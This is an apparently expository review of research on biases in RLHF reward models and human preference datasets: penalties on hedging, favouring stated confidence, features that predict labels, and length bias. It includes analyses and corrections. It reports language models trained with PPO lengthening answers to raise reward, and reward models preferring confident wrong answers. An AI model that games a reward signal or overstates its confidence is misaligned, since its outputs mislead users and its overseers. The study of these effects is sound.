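The study tested the OpenAssistant reward model on questions about the capital of a country, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Across 183 combinations of question and opening, the average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and weakeners means that a plain statement would beat a weakener 99.7% of the time. A strengthener would beat a weakener 93.5% of the time.

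The reward model's ranking matches the one in the labels, where plain texts also did best and texts with weakeners did worst. The effect looks far larger in the reward model, but the two tests are too different to show how much training amplified the bias. A weakener in the datasets is usually a few words in a longer text that differs from its competitor in many ways, while in the reward model test it is almost the entire response, which doesn't name a city. A fairer comparison would have both people and the reward model judge complete answers with and without the hedge.

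A penalty on weakeners could also explain how RLHF changes a model's language. In the GPT and Llama 2 models that the study tested in 2023, base models produced more weakeners than strengtheners, and the pattern reversed after RLHF. Training can cause this reversal just by making weakeners rarer, even if neither raters nor the reward model favours strengtheners over plain statements.

More recent reward models also penalise hedging in complete answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested significantly preferred incorrect answers stated directly to those stated with uncertainty. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. The study reduced this bias with a correction based on how the models' internal representations differ between answers with and without hedging. After the correction, the models favoured hedged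 answers more when their own confidence was lower.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of confidence stated as a number instead of through tone. They used responses from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. They added a line with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of each response, and a line with a score from 0 to 3 to another. A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and a model trained with DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, consistently ranked the copy with the higher confidence score above the other. This happened with both chosen and rejected responses, so the effect didn't depend on the quality of the response.

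Leng and colleagues point out that existing training data generally lacks explicit confidence scores, so the models can hardly have copied this bias directly from raters' preferences. They may have generalised from a confident tone in chosen responses, or associated high numbers with good work before they saw any preference labels. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Leng and colleagues' remedy was to train reward models further on labels produced by a rule. A chosen response should score higher with high confidence, and a rejected response should score higher with low confidence:

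Loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The retrained reward model scored rejected responses higher when they came with low confidence, and it still told chosen from rejected responses about as well as before when there were no confidence scores. The team then used it to train a Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average gap between the Llama model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

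## Seven datasets searched for whatever predicts the label

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to search seven preference datasets for recurring differences between responses, then checked which ones predict the label. This method can reveal preferences that researchers would miss by testing only for features they already had in mind, such as length, lists or an authoritative tone. Direct answers and structured formatting won more often in several datasets, but raters' preferences on jokes, informality and refusals conflict.

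People produced the labels in five of the datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, a newer release of the Reddit votes in SHP, PRISM and Community Alignment. For the last two, annotators discussed values and controversial topics with language models and compared four responses at a time. Movva and colleagues don't state who or what labelled the other two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture, so those results may not describe people's preferences. They excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because correctness may be the main reason for choosing a response to them.

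### How the method finds features

An embedding model from OpenAI first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between responses A and B, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning. For each dataset, the team therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to express this difference as a few active features and reconstruct it from them. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in an average pair. A feature's value is positive if A shows more of it and negative if B does.

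Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description whose results correlate best with the feature's values. If that correlation isn't statistically significant, the team drops the feature.

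The last step is a logistic regression of the label on one feature at a time, controlling for the difference in word count. The feature's coefficient, β, therefore measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice between two equally long responses. The regression doesn't control for the other 31 features.

Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, Δ, by comparing pairs in which A has more of the feature with pairs in which B has more. Suppose the response with the feature wins a share w of the time. With random order, A's chance of winning is w in the first group and 1 − w in the second, so

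Δ = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

Apart from the adjustment for length, Δ is on the same scale as 2p − 1, so a Δ of +19 points means the response with the feature wins 59.5% of the time, not 69%.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if paired responses differ in the relevant feature often enough for labels to reveal it. If both responses in nearly every pair consist of plain paragraphs, for example, the labels can't show whether annotators like lists. Whether a preference is measurable depends only on the responses, so a developer can check this before paying for labels. A preference is expressed if the feature predicts which response annotators chose.

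Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024 and about 8,000 from PRISM. One response had more bold or italic text than the other in 60% of the Arena pairs, but in only 2% of the PRISM pairs. When the responses did differ, the one with more of it won 56.5% of the time in the Arena and 67.5% in PRISM. Despite the higher win rate, PRISM scores only 0.01 on their "strength" measure, against 0.08 for the Arena, because so few of its pairs differ. The PRISM win rate rests on only about 160 pairs, too few for a reward model to learn much about bold text.

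How developers generate responses also determines what they can learn from the labels. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, yet the features in the two datasets have little in common. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or eco-friendly options. In HH-RLHF, none of the 24 features with a usable description concerns formatting. The responses may rarely have differed in their use of lists, so this doesn't show that the crowdworkers were indifferent to them.

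### How much the features explain

To find out how predictable the labels are, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset. They compared it with two regressions, one on the 32 features and one on all 1,536 embedding differences. The table gives each predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair in which A won above one in which B won. Chance is 0.5. The last column gives the 32-feature regression's improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's.

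| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covered six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict.

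The 93% for the Arena partly reflects how little the reward model could predict there. In HH-RLHF, most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings do far worse than the reward model. One reason may be that the embeddings cover only the responses. A refusal is often right when a red-teamer asks for help with a crime and wrong when someone asks for a recipe, but a method that ignores the prompt has to average the two cases. Adding terms for interactions between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which supports this explanation but leaves most of the gap to the reward model.

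### Formatting, detail, tone and hedging

For each dataset, the table lists the features closest to these four qualities. The first number is Δ in percentage points, with length held fixed, and the number in brackets is the percentage of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Formatting | Detail | Tone | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists, bold: +19 (45%) | structured detail with examples: +3 (14%) | no pleasantries: +5 (14%) | cautious, noncommittal framing: −21 (22%) |
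| Community Alignment | prose instead of lists: −48 (16%) | concrete, practical suggestions: +36 (24%) | optimistic, without critique: +12 (10%) | answer depends on the individual: +1 (12%) |
| HH-RLHF | none found | verbose, detailed: +2 (25%) | neutral, no profanity: +14 (11%) | uncertain or deflecting: −14 (23%) |
| PRISM | no lists or steps: +5 (16%) | informative answer of several sentences: +44 (23%) | neutral and formal: +9 (10%) | uncertain instead of answering: −10 (12%) |
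| Reddit | recommendations with lists, details and reasons: +4 (8%) | long explanation or anecdote: +29 (20%) | informal or slang: +7 (10%) | definitive answer: +8 (12%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | prose without numbered lists: −12 (7%) | brief reply without explanation: −28 (16%) | formal, bureaucratic: +5 (10%) | definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing: +9 (12%) |
| Tulu 3 | no Markdown: −13 (13%) | short, minimal response: −34 (42%) | serious, no humour: −12 (12%) | none found |

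Formatting has its largest effect in Community Alignment, where a response in prose beats one with a list only 26% of the time. When the team estimated a separate effect for each annotator, preferences varied more on this feature than on any other, and about 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

The +19 points in the Arena are consistent with the near-zero formatting coefficients from style control, because the regression here doesn't control for which models wrote the answers.

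Adjusting for length may also explain why two analyses of PRISM disagree. Movva and colleagues, who adjust for length, find a slight advantage for responses without lists (+5). Findeis and colleagues don't control for length, and they find that the response with more structured formatting wins 73% of the time when the two responses differ in formatting. PRISM responses with lists may win because they are longer and contain more information. The two analyses also use different pairs, since Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-ranked of the four responses.

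Most of the hedging features combine doubt with a failure to answer, but Findeis and colleagues measured the two separately. In PRISM, a response that acknowledged its limitations or uncertainty more than the other won 48% of the time, while one that refused to answer won 33.5%. The corresponding figures for the Arena are 41% and 12.5%. Some refusals probably also count as acknowledgements of limitations. If all of them did, then with refusals removed, the hedged response would win 51% of the remaining Arena pairs, and hedging would no longer be a disadvantage. That assumption is extreme, but the result suggests that users mind an unanswered question much more than an expression of doubt.

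PRISM annotators were less likely to choose a response if it asserted definitive opinions (−8) or if it declined to express an opinion on a controversial topic (−14).

### Jokes, informality and refusals

Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, the features in the table don't match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 features of general interest and had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each in 10,000 pairs per dataset. With length held fixed, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and in the Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM users disliked it, and that dislike was the largest effect of all.

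Findeis and colleagues' results also support this. The more humorous response won 69% of the time in the Arena and 42% in PRISM, and the more casual one won 60% and 35%. Only 1% of PRISM pairs differ in humour, compared with 5% in the Arena, so the PRISM figure for humour is imprecise. Context probably explains much of the contrast, since a joke may suit a casual chat, but someone who asks about abortion or religion may want a more serious answer.

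The largest effect in the Arena is a preference against refusals. Refusing a request has a Δ of −31 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 34.5%. Findeis and colleagues report a much lower win rate of 12.5%, possibly because refusals are short and their analysis includes any penalty for brevity. The autoencoder's feature may also include milder refusals, since it is active in 16% of pairs, while their annotator found refusals in only 7%.

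In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, the losing response usually declines a request for toxic or sexual content and the winning one complies. Responses that avoid sexual roleplay or descriptions also do worse (−14), even after the team excluded pairs with an explicit refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, responses that comply with violent or illegal requests do worse, with a Δ of −14. Combining the two datasets would give a reward model contradictory examples of how to treat harmful requests.

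The type of rater probably explains less of these contrasts than the prompts and responses do. Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of 10,000 pairs. Experts had the weakest preference for the more verbose response, with strengths of 0.30 and 0.32 in their two sets of labels, compared with 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for structured formatting increased in the same order, from 0.22 to 0.29. But the gap between experts and GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than the gap between datasets, where the strength for verbosity ranges from 0.16 in the Arena to 0.34 in MultiPref.

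### How well the descriptions fit

A short description can misrepresent what a feature responds to. GPT-5 mini's judgements based on the descriptions have an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' values, and about 20 of the 32 features per dataset pass the significance test. With 300 pairs, a correlation of roughly 0.18 passes, so some of the descriptions may fit poorly. These figures probably understate the fit somewhat, because GPT-5 mini can only answer A, B or neither, while the features vary continuously. Two simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse, with average correlations of 0.20 and 0.13.

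In the Reddit dataset, two features have nearly synonymous descriptions but Δs of opposite sign. "Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a Δ of +29, while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has a Δ of −10. At least one of the descriptions must therefore fit its feature poorly.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. GPT-5 found that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. A match counted regardless of direction, so an explanation praising lists would match a feature for prose. The result shows that the features often concern things annotators noticed, but it doesn't confirm whether each feature makes a response more or less likely to be chosen. Three outside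 researchers saw 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful, but they judged only the wording.

Findeis and colleagues' annotations have weaknesses too. Two of the researchers hand-labelled 101 Arena pairs. When both they and Gemini 2.5 Flash considered a trait relevant, Gemini picked the same response as they did 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness. Confidence ratings also depend on the annotator. Gemini rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as less confident than the older GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as more confident (0.44).

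### What overlapping features do to the estimates

Since each feature has its own regression, one feature's estimate can include the effect of another. In the Arena, cautious framing has a Δ of −21 and refusals −31. Suppose voters ignore caution itself, but the more cautious response is also the one that refuses in two thirds of the pairs that differ in caution. The estimate for caution would still be ⅔ × (−31), or about −21. The frequencies allow this much overlap, because caution is active in 22% of pairs, two thirds of which is about 15%, and refusal is active in 16%.

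Movva and colleagues checked for overlap by putting the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into one regression per dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 remained significant. They then added ten features per dataset from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and others in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles. This reduced the number to 34. Many features therefore help predict the label even after accounting for the others, but the effect sizes in the table come from the separate regressions and shouldn't be added together.

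An experiment on refusals provides stronger evidence than any of these regressions. The team reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, was 46.2%, up from 8.9% with the original labels. Scores on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, hardly changed. The team altered only the labels, so the original reward model had learned much of its bias against refusals from users' votes.

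## WebGPT and Stack Exchange: length in the labels and in the reward models trained on them

Singhal and colleagues measured how strongly length was associated with human labels and with the scores of reward models trained on them. In WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, raters chose the longer response in 55.7% of pairs, a correlation of 0.11 between length and preference. The reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Much of this difference arises because labels contain random variation in people's choices and scores don't, so the gap overstates how much the model amplified the raters' preference for length. After a correction for this variation, the labels could account for most of the scores' correlation with length on Stack Exchange, but not all of it on WebGPT.

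### The labels and the reward models

WebGPT was an OpenAI project in which a language model searched the web to answer questions. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that contractors made the comparisons and that the data company Surge AI helped collect data. The questions call for long answers, such as an explanation of why adults don't roll out of bed. The dataset has 19,600 pairs of answers, and the average answer is 169 tokens long.

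The Stack Exchange labels come from votes on answers to technical questions. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs, with answers averaging 236 tokens, and followed a Hugging Face procedure. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* matches a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one and keeps at most ten pairs per question. Its published steps don't include SHP's condition on posting time, so an answer may have more votes because it appeared earlier. If quick answers tend to be short, that advantage would weaken the link between length and votes.

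The team trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama 7B. To measure length bias, they had a language model write eight responses to each prompt, calculated the correlation between length and score for each prompt's responses, and averaged the correlations.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic accuracy, p | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Label-level correlation, 2p − 1 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
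| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Length is less closely linked to preference in WebGPT's labels than in Stack Exchange's, but WebGPT's reward model has the stronger correlation with length. In RLCD, the only synthetic dataset of the three studied, choosing the longer response matched the preference label 63.1% of the time. The reward model trained on RLCD was 80% accurate, and its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with length. A strong length correlation can therefore arise without human judgments.

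Whether a reward model's scores rise or fall with length depends on the preferences in its training labels. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. This supports the earlier conjecture that labelers often preferred short refusals in that part of the dataset.

### Why 0.11 and 0.72 are on different scales

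In the earlier example, raters chose the longer response in 60% of pairs. A reward model whose only input was which response was longer matched that rate by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher. Which response is longer has a correlation of 1 with the model's score difference but only 0.20 with the labels.

Each label records a single choice, which may differ from what most raters would choose or what the same rater would choose on another day. A reward model's score instead estimates raters' average preference for a response. Averaging removes random variation in the choices but keeps any systematic preference for length, so even if a reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, its scores will correlate more strongly with length than the labels do.

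Labels also take only two values, and 2p − 1 reduces length to two values as well. This alone makes 2p − 1 smaller than a correlation like the 0.72, even if the choices aren't random at all.

### Correcting for noise in the labels

Singhal and colleagues don't adjust for these differences, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation. For each pair of responses, let L be the difference in length and S the difference in how much raters like them on average. The rater chooses the first response if U = S + noise is positive. A faithful reward model's score difference equals S, so we need the correlation between L and S.

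If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with averages of zero and a correlation of ρ, they have the same sign with probability

agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

Applied to length and the label, this gives the correlation between L and U:

ρ(L, U) = sin[π(p − ½)]

This is sin(0.057π) = 0.18 for WebGPT and sin(0.096π) = 0.30 for Stack Exchange. These figures correct for reducing length and preference to two values each, but U still includes the noise.

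The same formula shows how much noise there is. A faithful reward model would predict the label with the highest attainable accuracy, a, because only the noise would cause it to err. So

ρ(S, U) = sin[π(a − ½)]

If the noise is unrelated to length, ρ(L, U) equals ρ(L, S) × ρ(S, U), and dividing gives

ρ(L, S) = sin[π(p − ½)] / sin[π(a − ½)]

Nobody has measured a for these datasets. Suppose first that the reward models were already as accurate as possible.

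| Step | WebGPT | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(L, U), from p | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| ρ(S, U), from the reward model's accuracy | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Length correlation of a faithful reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Length correlation of the actual reward model | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Both datasets imply a correlation of about 0.50. Stack Exchange has a stronger link between length and label, but its labels are also more predictable, and the two differences cancel. The actual correlation is close to 0.50 for the Stack Exchange reward model and well above it for the WebGPT one.

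Apart from sampling error, 0.50 is also the highest implied correlation possible under this calculation. The attainable accuracy can't be lower than what a reward model has achieved, and a higher one would mean less noise to correct for and so a lower correlation. If a perfect model could predict 70% of the WebGPT labels, the implied correlation would fall to 0.30. For Stack Exchange, an attainable accuracy of 75% would give 0.42. A correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT would require labels so noisy that no model could predict more than 58% of them, but this reward model predicted 61.5%. That accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, because the test set had about 1,600 pairs. Varying it by two standard errors in either direction gives implied correlations between 0.42 and 0.63.

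The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Differences in length and in preference are normally distributed and linearly related. A few extremely long responses could upset this.
- The noise doesn't depend on length. If raters read long responses less carefully, for instance, the correction would be wrong.
- The length-heuristic accuracy and the reward model's accuracy describe the same kind of pairs.
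- Length matters as much among the eight generated responses as among the responses that people judged.

The last assumption is the weakest. The WebGPT raters compared answers averaging 169 tokens, while the model that Singhal and colleagues started from wrote answers averaging 100. Stack Exchange voters judged answers written by people. Eight answers from one model to the same question probably differ less in accuracy and relevance than two answers from separate sources, so length probably accounts for more of the variation in their scores.

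To see how much this could matter, write S as the sum of a length part bL and everything else, Q, and assume that the two are unrelated:

ρ(L, S) = bσ(L) / √[b²σ(L)² + σ(Q)²]

where σ stands for the standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.50 among the labelled responses and Q varies only half as much among the generated ones, it rises to 0.76. This would be enough to explain the result for WebGPT without any bias from training. Starting from 0.30, however, Q would have to vary less than a third as much to produce a correlation of 0.72.

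### Similar accuracy with a weaker length correlation

Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on altered versions of the data and measured their length correlations in the same way. These comparisons don't depend on the correction.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: length correlation | Stack Exchange: accuracy | Stack Exchange: length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 |
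| With added mismatched pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| About half the pairs, those with low confidence | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 |

For the second row, the team added 25% more pairs. Each new pair used a response that had lost its original comparison as the chosen response, and a winning response to a different prompt as the rejected one. A model can get these pairs right by checking whether the response fits the prompt. Since winning responses are longer on average, the added pairs also slightly discourage the model from favoring longer responses.

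On WebGPT, this halved the length correlation from 0.72 without reducing accuracy. On Stack Exchange, accuracy rose while the correlation fell by a third. A reward model can therefore predict the original labels just as accurately while relying much less on length than the standard models did, even if the labels made length an easy feature to learn.

Balancing the data removed the positive correlation with length but reduced accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points. Balancing meant discarding pairs until, at each length difference, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable because length helps predict these labels. But under the same assumptions as before, losing only the information in length would have reduced accuracy by about 2 points on WebGPT and 3 on Stack Exchange. Balancing must also have made other features harder to learn, or the models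 may not have trained properly. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so balanced data doesn't guarantee an unbiased model.

### Confident predictions follow length

To find out how the bias develops, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data. After each pass except the first, they recorded the model's confidence in every training pair:

c = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

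A positive value means the model scored the chosen response higher, and a negative value means it scored the rejected response higher. The team averaged these values for each pair, grouped the pairs by average confidence, and calculated length-heuristic accuracy within each group.

Most pairs had a confidence close to zero, meaning that the models had learned little about them. Where confidence was high, the chosen response was usually longer. Where it was strongly negative, the rejected response was usually longer, so the models had made confident errors by favoring longer responses. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

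Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the preferred response, has a disproportionate influence on training. The pattern is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because a faithful reward model would show something similar. If its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with length, it would favour the longer response in about 88% of pairs whose scores differed by two standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.72, it would do so in 98%. In both cases, noise in the labels would make some of those confident predictions wrong.

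The last row of the table is a more direct test. If the easy pairs caused the bias, a model trained only on low-confidence pairs should show much less of it. On Stack Exchange the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also fell by more than 10 points. On WebGPT the correlation hardly changed, so the easy pairs can't be the only cause there.

A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. Reward models built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only marginally more accurate than those built on the 7-billion-parameter version.

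### What reinforcement learning did with the scores

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that raises the average score while penalising departures from the starting model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, where the starting model was already close to the maximum length of 256. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT and 248 on Stack Exchange.

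To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the team compared answers from before and after training within 20-token length bands. Improvement at a given length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack Exchange. The 2% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty kept the trained model closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

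In another experiment, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

OpenAI models acting as simulated annotators compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula won 56% of the time, and the one trained with the learned reward model won 58%. On Stack Exchange, the figures were 59% and 58%. By these judgments, the learned reward models improved answers hardly more than a simple length target did.

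Even if the judges favour length, that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of only 48%. The model trained on the length formula did better with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers.

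PPO with the reward model trained on length-balanced Stack Exchange data shortened answers to 148 tokens, and these answers won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. The balanced reward model was less accurate on held-out labels, but it was the better training signal by this measure.

### Measuring people and models on the same pairs

Examining the reward model's choices on the labelled pairs themselves removes the uncertainty about different response samples. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this for HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chose the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, close to the 58.9% that Baumgärtner and colleagues found in the core helpfulness data. The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B.

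| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

The difference between the last two columns doesn't measure how much training amplified the bias. Any model that has learned a real preference for length will do better when the chosen response is longer. What can be compared with the labels is how often the model itself picks the longer response. It does so when it is right about a pair with a longer chosen response or wrong about a pair with a longer rejected one:

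share = 0.58 × 0.807 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.569) = 65%

For Gemma the share is 69%. Both shares are higher than the crowdworkers' 58%, but a faithful reward model would also exceed 58%, because it doesn't make random choices.

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar data for OpenAssistant, where volunteers ranked several responses to each prompt. The top-ranked response was longer than the second-ranked one in 59.78% of test pairs. The reward models' accuracy depended heavily on which response was longer.

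| Length difference in words, chosen minus rejected | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| −100 or less | 9% | 18% |
| −100 to −50 | 6% | 9% |
| −50 to 0 | 39% | 40% |
| 0 to 50 | 84% | 68% |
| 50 to 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 or more | 96% | 88% |

When people preferred a response that was at least 50 words shorter, these models nearly always picked the longer one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 368 pairs. Based on the group sizes this implies, the Qwen model picks the longer response about 84% of the time and the Llama model about 75%.

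The next table puts all these results on the same scale. The last column corrects for noise by treating the highest accuracy that any reward model achieved on the original test pairs as the attainable accuracy. Its values are therefore upper limits, subject to sampling error and the assumptions above. The reward model's share comes from its correlation with length for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and from its choices on the labelled pairs for the other datasets.

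| Dataset and reward model | People pick the longer | Reward model picks the longer | Upper limit for a faithful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Llama 7B | 56% | 76% | 65% |
| Stack Exchange, Llama 7B | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 64% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 64% |
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2-1.5B | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| OpenAssistant, Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 75% | 75% |

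In HH-RLHF, the Qwen model picks the longer response about as often as the labels can justify, while the Gemma model does so more often. Both were trained on the same 30,000 pairs, so the difference must come at least partly from the starting model or its training.

The OpenAssistant figures are less certain because the test set is small. An accuracy 2.5 points higher or lower, about one standard error, would move the upper limit to 71% or 83%. The limit is also high because none of the models was very accurate. The Llama model predicted only 57.9% of the labels, slightly fewer than always picking the longer response would have. Judging by the size of the test set, the team had only about 2,300 pairs to train each reward model, and length may be one of the few features a model can learn from so little data.

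Cai and colleagues also found that these models made little use of the prompt. When they replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation, accuracy stayed near 60%, and the models picked the same response as before in more than 85% of cases. Length may not be the only reason, since fluent writing is also recognisable without a prompt. But a model that doesn't use the prompt can't adjust its scores for questions that need only a short answer.

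Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, sorted responses into five length classes and selected only Chatbot Arena pairs in which the winning answer was at least two classes shorter than the losing one. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the winning answer higher in 24.9% of these pairs.

This test would be hard even for a faithful reward model, because it contains only pairs in which voters went against the general tendency. With the HH-RLHF figures above and a length difference of 1.5 standard deviations, a faithful model would be right about 45% of the time. The actual result is much lower, which suggests a bias beyond that in the labels. However, the same reward model averaged 48.6% on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%, so its result is weak evidence about more capable models. Two models from the same family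 reached 49% and 51% on the Arena pairs after full retraining on pairs that separate length from content, but neither did much better than chance on RewardBench.

Later reward models tend to have lower correlations between length and reward than those Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The reward model scored the longest response highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. *One Bias After Another* found rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench 2. These figures seem to pool responses to different prompts, which can hide a stronger correlation among responses to the same prompt. Neither comparison includes human labels for the same pairs.

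### Whether each extra word counts the same

Many methods for removing length bias assume that reward rises linearly with length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), for example, models the length part of the reward as a constant times the number of tokens. If an extra 50 tokens add more reward to a short response than to a long one, a linear correction will remove too little from short responses and too much from long ones.

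Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption with a small neural network that predicts reward from length alone and can fit a curve of any shape. On HH-RLHF, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then much more slowly, and in some cases fell slightly. Cai and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhao's, describe a strong linear correlation on OpenAssistant, with responses of up to about 1,000 words.

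Both findings may be correct for their own data. Half the responses in HH-RLHF are shorter than about 55 tokens, so a reward model trained on it has relatively few long ones to learn from and may learn little about them. Cai and colleagues also base their description on a plot of scores against length and don't report a comparison with a curved fit, and a correlation can be high even when the relationship is curved. Neither analysis separates responses to different prompts, so the flat part of Zhao and colleagues' curve could partly reflect which prompts get long answers.

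Zhao and colleagues used their fitted curve to retrain the reward models. The new objective rewards accurate predictions of the labels and penalises any correlation with the reward that length alone would predict:

Loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)) + |correlation(R, reward predicted from length)|

Training alternates between the reward model and the curve so that the curve continues to fit the remaining length bias. The table compares the result with a penalty proportional to length and with ODIN, which separates length from quality but also assumes a linear relationship. Each entry gives accuracy first when the chosen response is longer, then when the rejected response is longer.

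| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% / 56.9% | 80.9% / 47.6% |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% / 59.0% | 79.4% / 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% / 59.5% | 76.8% / 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% / 65.7% | 69.1% / 66.4% |

The fitted curve reduced the imbalance far more than the linear methods did, while overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. As in Singhal and colleagues' experiment with mismatched pairs, models that rely on length to very different degrees can predict the labels about equally well. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model favors length by the right amount.

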